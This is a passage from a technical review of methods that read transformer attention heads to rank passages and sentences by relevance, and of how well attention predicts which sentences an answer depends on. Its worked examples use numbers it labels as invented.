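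In Qwen3-4B, eight CoRe heads, less than 1% of the total, reached an average nDCG@10 of 52.4 on 15 BEIR datasets with 40 candidates per question. The first-stage retriever that supplied the candidates scored 49.1. Adding up all the heads scored only 49.2, even with calibrated ICR. In Mistral 7B, the eight CoRe heads scored 50.9, while all the heads together scored 47.9, which was worse than the retriever's 49.1.

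Adding more heads soon stops helping. On one dataset of web questions, the ranking was best with four heads in Llama and nine in Mistral, and further heads lowered the score. The choice of heads depended little on the data used to select them. With biomedical, financial or fact-checking data, at least six of the eight heads stayed the same and the average score changed by at most 0.3.

The best heads are in the middle layers, so the later layers are mostly unnecessary for ranking. The researchers removed the last half of the layers and found nearly the same ranking quality, with up to 40% less memory and 20% less time. For Llama, this result follows from how a transformer works. Its eight heads all lie in layers 8 to 14 of 32, and a layer's attention depends only on the layers before it, so removing the last 16 can't change their weights. The experiment does show that the relevance information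 is already available halfway through the model.

CoRe works less well when "relevant" has an unusual meaning. In the Quora dataset, the task is to find a question that means the same as the given one, and in ArguAna it is to find a counter-argument. With a general instruction to find relevant information, Qwen's eight heads scored 81.2 on Quora, below the retriever's 86.7. Asking for a question with the same meaning raised this to 88.4. On ArguAna, a similar change raised the score from 52.9 to 56.3, about level with the retriever. The same heads can therefore rank the same passages differently depending on how the prompt describes the task.

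### Learning a weight for every head

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel*, rank individual sentences, which is closer to the bridge example than ranking whole passages. Their purpose is to shorten long texts before another model reads them. They use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with 24 layers of 14 heads, or 336 heads in total. At the last position of the prompt, they calculate what share of each head's attention to the context goes to each sentence. They leave out attention to anything outside the context, so a sink on the start token doesn't count. A sentence's score is

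$$\hat{y}(s) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{h=1}^{336} w_h\, a_h(s)\Big)$$

where a is the sentence's share in head h, w is a learned weight for that head, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. The language model itself doesn't change. To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues used questions that the model answered well with the context but not without it. They labelled a sentence as positive if it contained the answer or, in one dataset, if annotators had marked it as a supporting fact. They also shuffled the sentences so that the read-out couldn't learn to favour certain positions.

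A head's learned weight can be negative, in which case more attention from that head lowers a sentence's score, whereas in a simple sum it would raise it. In a sample of 100 questions, several heads with strongly negative weights attended mostly to sinks or to the question and very little to the supporting facts. Setting all the negative weights to zero lowered the average result on 12 tasks from 35.87 to 34.71. The loss was mostly small, but on questions about long stories the result fell from 22.73 to 17.03.

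These scores measure how well a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, did its task with only the selected sentences, up to 2,000 tokens, not how well the sentences were ranked. Sentences chosen by raw attention gave 28.72, compared with 35.87 for Sentinel and 36.27 for the full text. Adding up 14 retrieval heads gave 35.04, so most of the improvement over raw attention doesn't require learning a weight for every head. When only a tenth of each text could be kept, Sentinel's advantage over raw attention grew, with scores of 35.00 and 23.53.

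Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on the question or just on which sentences look important. They took 100 questions about scientific papers, kept only 256 tokens of each paper, and measured the answers by F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. F1 was 29.62% when Sentinel selected sentences for the right question, 6.92% when it selected them for a different question about the same paper, and 3.16% when it used a general instruction to summarise. The attention weights therefore contain information about which sentences help answer the particular question, not only about the topic.

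### Comparing with the ranking the model writes

The obvious alternative is to ask the model for a ranking. RankGPT, a method from 2023, numbers the passages and has the model write the numbers in order of relevance. For long lists, the model sorts 20 passages at a time in a sliding window that moves by ten, so that relevant passages can move towards the top.

A written ranking can be bad because the model judges relevance badly or because it fails to produce a usable list, for example by leaving out passages or ignoring the requested format. Reading the attention weights always produces a complete ranking, so when written rankings score lower on average, the cause may be unusable lists rather than poor judgement. The table shows average nDCG@10 for rankings written by a model and rankings read from the same model's attention weights. The studies used different datasets and numbers of candidates,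 so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Written | Read, all heads | Read, selected heads | Usable lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 46.6 | – | 34.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 48.6 | 49.1 | – | 99.2% |
| *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* | Llama-3.1 8B | 46.3 | 48.5 | 49.7 (QRHead) | – |
| *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* | Llama-3.1 70B | 51.9 | 47.1 | 50.1 (QRHead) | – |
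| *HeadRank* | Qwen3 0.6B | 38.0 | 39.2 | 41.1 (CoRe) | 76.6% |
| *HeadRank* | Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 (QRHead) | 95.8% |

Mistral's written rankings scored 40.1, the same as BM25. But Mistral produced a usable list only about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that it judges relevance badly. Llama-3.1 8B almost always followed the format, and reading its attention beat its written rankings by only half a point on average.

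The difference between the two rankings is small on average but varies widely between datasets. On FEVER, where the task is to find evidence for or against a claim, the ranking read from attention scored 84.5 and the written one 66.7. The difference was greatest for claims that the evidence contradicts. One false claim was that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. ICR ranked the passage about that film first, with high weights on the name of the real director, George A. Romero. The written ranking put that passage 28th and a passage about a film that Kieślowski did direct first.

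The written ranking scored higher on a set of web searches (63.9 against 51.9) and on DBPedia, a dataset of searches for people, places and things (41.4 against 35.3). Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama's training included similar ranking data for web searches. They attribute the DBPedia result to attention giving higher scores to passages that repeat the question's words, the same mistake found in the written ranking for Kieślowski.

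Written rankings do worst on very long inputs. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* tested Llama-3.1-8B on chat histories of about 115,000 tokens and measured recall, the share of the relevant parts that appeared in the top ten. Recall was 91.8% with the QRHeads and 85.3% with all heads together. It was 4.0% when the model wrote the ranking in one go and 9.0% with the sliding window. BM25, which doesn't take meaning into account, reached 67.5%. A language model with any ability to judge relevance should beat 4%, so it probably failed because it couldn't produce a proper list of so many items.

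Results on BEIR support this interpretation. When the same model was asked to rank 200 passages at once, its written rankings scored exactly the same as BM25's original order on 8 of 11 datasets. This would happen if the model repeated the prompt's order, or if its lists were unusable and the original order was kept. With the sliding window, its average score rose from 38.4 to 46.3.

Larger models are better at writing rankings. With the sliding window, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51.9, ahead of both ways of reading its attention, but this took more than 200 rounds of text generation. In *HeadRank*'s tests, the written ranking was the worst of the three methods for Qwen3 0.6B but the best by a small margin for Qwen3 4B. Attention is therefore most useful when the model is small or the input is very long, but it is not generally a more accurate guide than a written ranking to what the model can judge.

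### The methods of 2026

Newer methods try to fix specific weaknesses of these read-outs. *HeadRank* addresses the almost identical attention scores that passages in the middle of a long list receive. It uses 211 labelled questions to train the model so that a few selected heads give more attention to more relevant passages. It trains on pairs of passages with neighbouring relevance grades, such as 3 and 2, which are the hardest to tell apart. The average for Qwen3 4B rose to 46.7, above the 44.9 it scored when writing out its ranking. But this training changes the attention itself, so the result shows that attention can be trained to rank well, not that the original model's attention already did.

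In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and choose different heads for different questions. For each training question, they search a pool of 64 good heads for the combination of up to eight that gives the best nDCG@10. They then train a small extra model to predict the right heads from the question. Their method, RouteHead, scored 50.5 on BEIR with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50.0 for QRHead and 48.5 for all heads.

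In the same comparison, CoRe scored 47.5, below the sum of all heads. The study that introduced CoRe found it ahead of both alternatives on the same model, but the two studies used different first-stage searches and different numbers of candidates (200 versus 40). CoRe also did better than QRHead in Tian and colleagues' own tests on BRIGHT, a benchmark where recognising a relevant passage takes some reasoning. So claims that one way of choosing heads is better than another by a point or two are unreliable for now.

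BRIGHT is also a hard test for rankings that a model writes out as text. RankGPT scored 18.8 there with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while RouteHead scored 19.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. BM25 alone scored 13.7.

Many of the same researchers wrote Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, which corrects the scores without any training. One correction deals with attention's preference for words from the question. If a question word appears in df of the N candidates, the method multiplies the attention to that word by

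$$w = \frac{\log\frac{N+1}{df+1}}{\log(N+1)}$$

In the bridge example, "bridge" appears in three of the four sentences and has a weight of 0.14, while "closed" appears in only one and has a weight of 0.57. S4 would therefore gain little from mentioning a bridge. A second correction slightly lowers the score of a passage whose attention falls on only a few tokens. Together, the two corrections raised QRHead's average on Llama-3.1-8B from 50.0 to 50.9. This small gain suggests that either these biases do limited harm after calibration and head selection, or the corrections remove only part of them.

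*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention from written reasoning, because a question often lacks the words needed to recognise good evidence, such as the name of a person who connects two documents. One model writes out its reasoning about the question and the candidate passages. A second model reads the same prompt plus this reasoning, and ranks the passages by the attention they get from the reasoning tokens in just two heads. The researchers chose these heads with 800 labelled examples and trained both models together on 38,000 questions.

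With 4-billion-parameter models, this method averaged 82.23 nDCG@10 on nine benchmarks. The first-stage search scored 70.27, and ReasonRank-32B, a much larger model that reasons and then writes out a ranking, scored 78.34. Without training, the same kind of model scored below ReasonRank-32B, with 76.12 when the attention came from the question and 77.52 when it came from the reasoning. Yan and colleagues note that training rewards the reasoning only for producing good rankings, so people may not be able to read it.

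### What the labels add

All of these methods use relevance labels except ICR, and ReAttn when it builds on ICR. QRHead, CoRe and RouteHead use the labels only to choose which heads to read. Choosing eight heads out of more than a thousand can't add knowledge about relevance to a model, so the information must already be in the attention weights. This information is also fairly general. The eight heads that CoRe selected with English questions improved rankings of documents in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Sentinel's weights, also fitted on English questions, worked on Chinese tasks.

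But someone without labels wouldn't know which heads to read. And if researchers keep the heads that agree best with human judgements, later agreement shows only that relevance can be decoded from those heads, not that the model ranks the passages that way when it answers. Studying the answer itself requires a different target, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their coefficients to the effect of removing parts of the text.

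A model's attention heads can rank text well even when the model judges claims poorly from that text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* reports a test in which models checked claims about novels of about 90,000 tokens. Ranking chapters with the QRHeads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama put 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, almost as many as the 98.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each model then judged the claims using the top five chapters from its own heads' ranking. The large model was right 74.1% of the time and the small one only 24.4%.

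## What a sentence contributes beyond its attention weight

Even in a well-chosen head, an attention weight is only the number by which the head multiplies a value vector. It doesn't show how long that vector is, which words its information came from, or why the head attended to that position. Researchers have proposed corrections for all three problems, mostly by studying BERT, and some work better than others on current models.

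### The length of the value vector

A large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted vector. They combine the matrix that produces the value vector with the matrix that the layer applies to the head's output, and call the result f. The contribution of token j to position t is then

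$$c_{t,j} = \lVert \alpha_{t,j}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{t,j}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

where x is the vector at position j as it enters the layer. In the bridge example, suppose the vectors have the following invented lengths, and that all the tokens in a sentence share the same vector.

| Part of the prompt | Attention mass | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
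| S1 (council meeting) | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| S2 (closed in 1987 after a flood) | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| S3 (closure cut off the mill) | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 |
| S4 (new bridge nearby) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The start token gets half the attention but contributes the least, and S1 drops from first place among the sentences to third. Calibration also moved S2 and S3 to the top, but it did so by removing attention that doesn't depend on the question, whereas this measure discounts attention to short vectors.

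However, a vector's length doesn't indicate its direction. If the vectors for S2 and S3, with lengths of 0.22 and 0.14, pointed in opposite directions, their sum would have a length of only 0.08. A long vector can also carry information irrelevant to the answer.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. These tokens matter much less when measured by contribution, because their large weights tend to go with short vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

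Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but word frequency had almost no relation to the attention weights (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, an effect that attention mass doesn't measure.

The researchers then tested the measure against human judgement. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer reduced errors much more than correcting for length.

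The start token's value vector is also very short in current decoder models (those with a causal mask). *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found this in a first-layer head of Llama 3.1 8B, where the vectors for punctuation were short too, but not as short. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start token's vector matters by setting it to zero. Doing this only in heads that gave the token more than 0.75 of their attention barely changed Qwen3-8B's average score on nine benchmarks, from 70.36 to 70.38. Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.10, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.4 to 50.3. The paper calls the loss from zeroing the vector in every head negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-14B (66.91 to 65.90) but not for Qwen3-8B.

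Fu and colleagues also show that the sink's weight works like a volume control. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$o_t \approx (1 - \alpha_{t,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{\alpha}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where the weights with a tilde are the remaining weights, rescaled to sum to 1. In the bridge example, the first factor is 0.5, and rescaling the sentence scores to sum to 1 would hide it. In models with gated attention, the contribution also depends on the gate.

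Some attention sinks do affect the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Sinks with short value vectors may also be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video as well as text, argues that the sink adds the same small vector to the output at every position. Removing the attention to the sink did not improve these models. A constant vector can affect the output without favouring any sentence, so a ranking of sentences can still leave it out.

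### Attention to mixtures of words

After the first layer, the vector at a word's position no longer represents only that word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this in BERT by calculating how strongly a small change to each input word would affect the vector at each position. A position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total effect after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Yet the original word could still be identified from 93% of the final vectors. A vector can therefore identify its own word even when most of its information comes from other words.

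In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used the same technique to test what attention weights describe. In 90% of heads, the weights correlated above 0.85 with the influence of the vectors that entered the layer. In the last four layers, their median correlation with the influence of the original words was below 0.25. Attention weights are thus a good guide to which of its immediate inputs a head draws on, but in late layers they are a poor guide to which original words influence it.

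Pascual and colleagues also found that BERT stores general context at the separator positions. This is compatible with the small contributions Kobayashi and colleagues found there, because Pascual and colleagues' technique shows which words influence a head's output but not how large that output is.

In a decoder, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the bridge example, positions in S3 can hold information from S2 but not the reverse. S3 reads "The closure of the old bridge in 1987 cut the mill off from the road", and S2 also contains "1987". If a head attends to the "1987" in S3, some of what it receives may come from S2, yet the attention mass attributes all of it to S3. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this kind of indirect influence, through the tokens in between, from a token's direct influence on a later position.

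### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Both first average the attention heads in each layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position. To account for this, both methods assume that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector, so they replace the attention matrix A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix.

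Consider an invented model with two layers, in which S2, S3 and the question take up one position each, in that order. Each row below contains the attention weights from one position:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the question gives S3 three times as much attention as S2 (0.6 against 0.2). But in the first layer, S3 took most of its attention output from S2. Attention rollout accounts for this by multiplying the adjusted matrices:

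$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.52 & 0.48 & 0 \\ 0.28 & 0.24 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row gives the result for the question. Information from S2 can reach the question by three routes: through S2's own position (0.1 × 1), through S3's (0.3 × 0.4) and through the question's (0.6 × 0.1). These add up to 0.28, so S2 now ranks above S3, which has 0.24.

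Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so S2 gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 and S3 gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. These values don't have to sum to 1.

Rollout and flow both ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward parts of the layers. Abnar and Zuidema still got good results with them on a small six-layer model they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger model that classified film reviews, they instead compared the methods with gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to the input. All three correlations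 were between 0.09 and 0.14, so the success on verbs may not extend to other tasks.

Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, without the added identity matrix, the first token's share of influence under rollout approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps its share and gains more from the other positions at every layer. The example above has the same problem even with the identity matrix. Adding a third layer with the same weights as the second raises S2's share from 0.28 to 0.42, mostly because S2 comes first.

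Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested rollout on ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They compared its predictions with each position's influence on the next token, which they measured with gradients and averaged over many texts. On average, rollout misplaced influence by 62% of the text's length when it used attention alone and by 60% with Abnar and Zuidema's fixed half.

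The error fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the fixed half with an estimate for each layer of how much attention changes the vectors. For the newer models, they also included the value vectors and output matrices. But this does not make rollout a reliable way to rank sentences, because they predicted the average influence of each position, not the influence of particular words in a particular prompt. For the five older models, the predictions still matched well after the researchers removed all information about content from the attention weights.

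### When different weights give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head can often produce exactly the same output from different attention weights. Suppose a head's value vectors have one entry each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, as do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token ranks first in one case and last in the other, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

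In general, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output when the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a value vector by more than one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries and those of Llama 3 8B have 128, so the limits are 65 and 129 tokens. The 50-token bridge prompt is below both. With a 10,000-token prompt, there are at least 9,871 independent ways to shift the weights in a Llama head without changing its output, as long as no weight becomes negative. The proof depends only on the weighted sum of value vectors, so it applies to decoders too.

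The result is weaker when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the other weights are close to zero and can hardly go down, which leaves little room for alternatives. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) also object that the head must be able to compute the alternative weights from its query and key vectors. They trained a small classifier on film reviews and made 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. The head couldn't have produced any of them, because its query and key vectors had too few entries. However, the alternatives were random, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are unique more often than the proof suggests, but not always.

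Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which agrees with the findings of Kobayashi and colleagues. But effective attention can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a share of attention.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a variant whose weights always sum to 1, and offer a proof that they are never negative. The example with the values 1, 2 and 3 contradicts this. If the original weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, and the output is still 1.03.

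### Why a head attends to a position

None of these corrections explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. That depends on how the head computes its query and key vectors, which researchers call its QK circuit. The value vectors and output matrix, which determine what the head copies, form its OV circuit. A head could attend to S2 because S2 contains a year, mentions a bridge or follows a full stop, and the attention weight could be 0.11 in each case.

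Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool from Anthropic for investigating such reasons, which they tested on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model. It relies on features, which are directions in a model's vectors that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. If the vector at each position is roughly a sum of active features, the attention score before the softmax splits into a sum over pairs:

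$$q_t \cdot k_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b x_a\, y_b\, (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K f_b)$$

Here x and y are the strengths of the features at the attending and attended positions, f is a feature's direction, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce query and key vectors. The largest terms show which pairs of features raise the score most. A similar sum for the OV circuit shows what the head copies.

One of their examples is an induction head, a head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. In a poem, one such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The attribution showed that it did so because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then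 copied the line break. The head was therefore matching sounds instead of words, which the attention weight alone could not have shown.

Other heads were much harder to understand. One gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues first tested this head on 185 simpler sentences they wrote, each listing five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the weight from the country's name to the foreign city was higher than to any of the other four. So this head tends to attend to what doesn't fit, and treating its weights as relevance would wrongly rank the foreign city first.

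The word "a" doesn't name a place, but the attribution showed a feature for Zambia at that position. The researchers traced it to an earlier head, which had copied it from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median was 0.27. So the weight on "a" depended on a word elsewhere in the text, which is the mixing problem again, in a current type of decoder. Even so, Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what this head does, because many of its real examples don't clearly fit the pattern.

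The head closest to a relevance ranking was also difficult to describe. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer that the model has already marked as correct, and in other texts it seems to attend to other content marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test. If they are right, the head's weights reflect what earlier layers have already marked as relevant, and explaining the weights would require finding out how those layers do this.

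Attributions for single examples can also fail to show a head's limits. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and its attributions suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of those years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The method also examines only one pair of tokens at a time, while the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. A head might attend to S3 only when S2 is absent, because S2 scores higher, and the attribution for S3 alone would not show this. Since the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, one could compare the attributions for two tokens to see which features give one the higher score. This comparison would explain a ranking within one head but would not show whether the model's answer depends on it.

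## Whether attention predicts which sentences the answer depends on

A sentence influences an answer if removing it makes the answer less likely, whether or not the sentence supports the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a sentence and writes something false. Nothing in the text supports the false statement, but the misread sentence still influenced it. A sentence can also support an answer without influencing it, for example when the model had already learned the answer in training.

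Removing sentences to see whether the answer changes takes many extra runs of the model, while attention weights come from a single run, so it would be useful if the weights could predict the effect of removing a sentence. Averaging the weights of all heads predicts this well for some models and badly for others. Learned combinations of heads are more reliable, but they can also fail when several sentences support the same answer.

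### Two measures of influence

The top-k drop tests whether the highest-scoring sentences matter. If R is the model's original answer and C is the full text, it is

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the } k \text{ top-scoring sentences})$$

A large drop means the scoring method found sentences the answer depends on. In the bridge example, suppose the model answers "1987" with the following invented probabilities, and removing S1 or S4 makes no difference.

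| Sentences removed | Probability of "1987" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0 |
| S2 (closed in 1987 after a flood) | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| S3 (closure cut off the mill) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| S2 and S3 | 0.03 | 3.47 |

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random removals instead. Each trial i keeps a random set of sentences K, and the sum of their scores τ serves as a prediction of how likely the answer still is. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between these predictions and the actual probabilities:

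$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid K_i)\big\}_i,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{s \in K_i} \tau_s\big\}_i\Big)$$

The next table shows both measures for three ways of scoring the four sentences. The LDS covers all 16 combinations of kept and removed sentences.

| Scores | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention mass | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
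| Calibrated attention | 0 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.47 | 1 |
| Loss of probability when removed alone | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.47 | 1 |

Raw attention ranks the council meeting first, so removing the two sentences it ranks highest leaves S3 in place and the answer hardly changes. The calibrated scores do as well as possible on both measures, but a perfect LDS only means that the order is right. The scores in the last row imply that removing both S2 and S3 would lower the probability by 0.03, but it actually lowers it by 0.93.

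### Why single removals miss redundant sentences

Either S2 or S3 is enough for the answer, so removing only one has almost no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence relevant to a statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. By that rule, no sentence in the bridge example is relevant to the year of the closure. In a real prompt, even the ranking could be wrong, because changing the prompt's length or wording shifts the probability a little. This shift could easily exceed 0.02 and rank an irrelevant sentence first.

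Removing several sentences at once solves much of this problem. ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, records the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that uses which sentences were kept to predict the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1−p)). Each sentence's coefficient is its influence score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one case, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

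In the bridge example, a quarter of the random removals would remove both S2 and S3. An ordinary linear fit to the four probabilities above, with equal weight on each, gives coefficients of 3.42 for S2 and 3.23 for S3, so both now count as important. The fit is still only approximate. It adds up separate effects, so it can't capture the fact that either sentence is enough, and it predicts a probability of 0.78 without S2 when the actual figure is 0.94.

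Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two sets of questions and a set of news articles to summarise, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 removals, it matched or beat all the alternatives, including single removals. One alternative summed the attention weights on a sentence, averaged over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, so how well this measure predicts a sentence's influence can depend on the model.

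### Learning which heads predict influence

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ask whether a better combination of heads would solve this. Their method, AT2, gives every head h a coefficient θ and scores a sentence by

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, m_h(s)$$

where m is the attention mass on the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. With equal coefficients, this would be the plain average. Sentinel also learns one weight per head, but it learns from labels of relevance, while AT2 learns from the model's own behaviour.

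The researchers train the coefficients on 2,000 examples, each with a text, a question and the model's answer. For each example, they hide a random half of the tokens 32 times and record the probability of the original answer, which takes 64,000 runs in total. They hide a token by preventing every head in every layer from attending to it. The coefficients start out equal, and training adjusts them so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the answer. After training, scoring a new answer doesn't require hiding any tokens.

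In tests on 400 examples from each of four datasets, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style fits that used many removals, up to 256, for every new example. This was true in both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The tests measured the LDS and the drop from removing the top five sources. Plain averaging did poorly in Phi-3.5-mini. In the football report, for instance, it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

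The learned coefficients transferred across tasks. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on examples from the task being tested, and coefficients learned with single tokens also worked for whole sentences. But the coefficients differed between models, with the largest mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly over the layers in Llama. Someone with a new model would therefore have to run the removals once to find out which heads' attention is predictive.

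These results show that attention weights contain a good deal of information about influence, but we need removals to guide how we interpret them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two limits. First, the score adds up the effects of separate sources, so it ignores interactions between them, such as the one between S2 and S3. Second, attention helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the token the model writes. If a model gave "1987" a probability of 0.5 and "1978" a probability of 0.4, its heads would probably attend to the evidence for both years.

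### When several sentences support the same answer

Redundancy is a problem for attention weights as well as for removing one sentence at a time. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use the term "dispersion" to describe how attention spreads over several passages that lead to the same answer. Suppose a head gives a score of 5 to each token that states the answer and 0 to every other token in a 50-token text. If only one token states the answer, it gets a weight of 0.75. With two such tokens, each gets 0.43, and with five, each gets 0.19.

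They also prove an upper limit for the largest weight among m tokens that can lead to the answer:

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\,\lambda/d}\right)}$$

Here q is the query vector, d is its number of entries, and λ measures how much the tokens' key vectors vary. If the key vectors are identical, λ is zero and no token can get an attention weight above 1/m. When the vectors vary, the limit is not very informative, because for any fixed λ above zero it approaches 1 as m grows. In practice, the largest weight did fall as the researchers replaced more of the irrelevant passages with passages that led to the same answer.

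Dispersion doesn't change the ranking within a single head. In the invented example, a token that states the answer always gets about 148 times the weight of one that doesn't. But dispersion can change the ranking when one adds up the weights from several heads. If a second head always gives an irrelevant sentence a weight of 0.5, that sentence ranks below a single supporting token with 0.75 but above two supporting tokens with 0.43 each.

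AttnTrace makes two changes to the plain average. It scores a passage by the mean weight of its five most-attended tokens instead of all its tokens, because only a few tokens in an important passage get high weights. Many of these are full stops, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to gather information about the sentence. If so, a full stop with a high weight is not always a meaningless sink. AttnTrace also repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages and averages the results. If five passages support the answer, a selection contains only two of them on average, so attention is split among fewer supporting passages.

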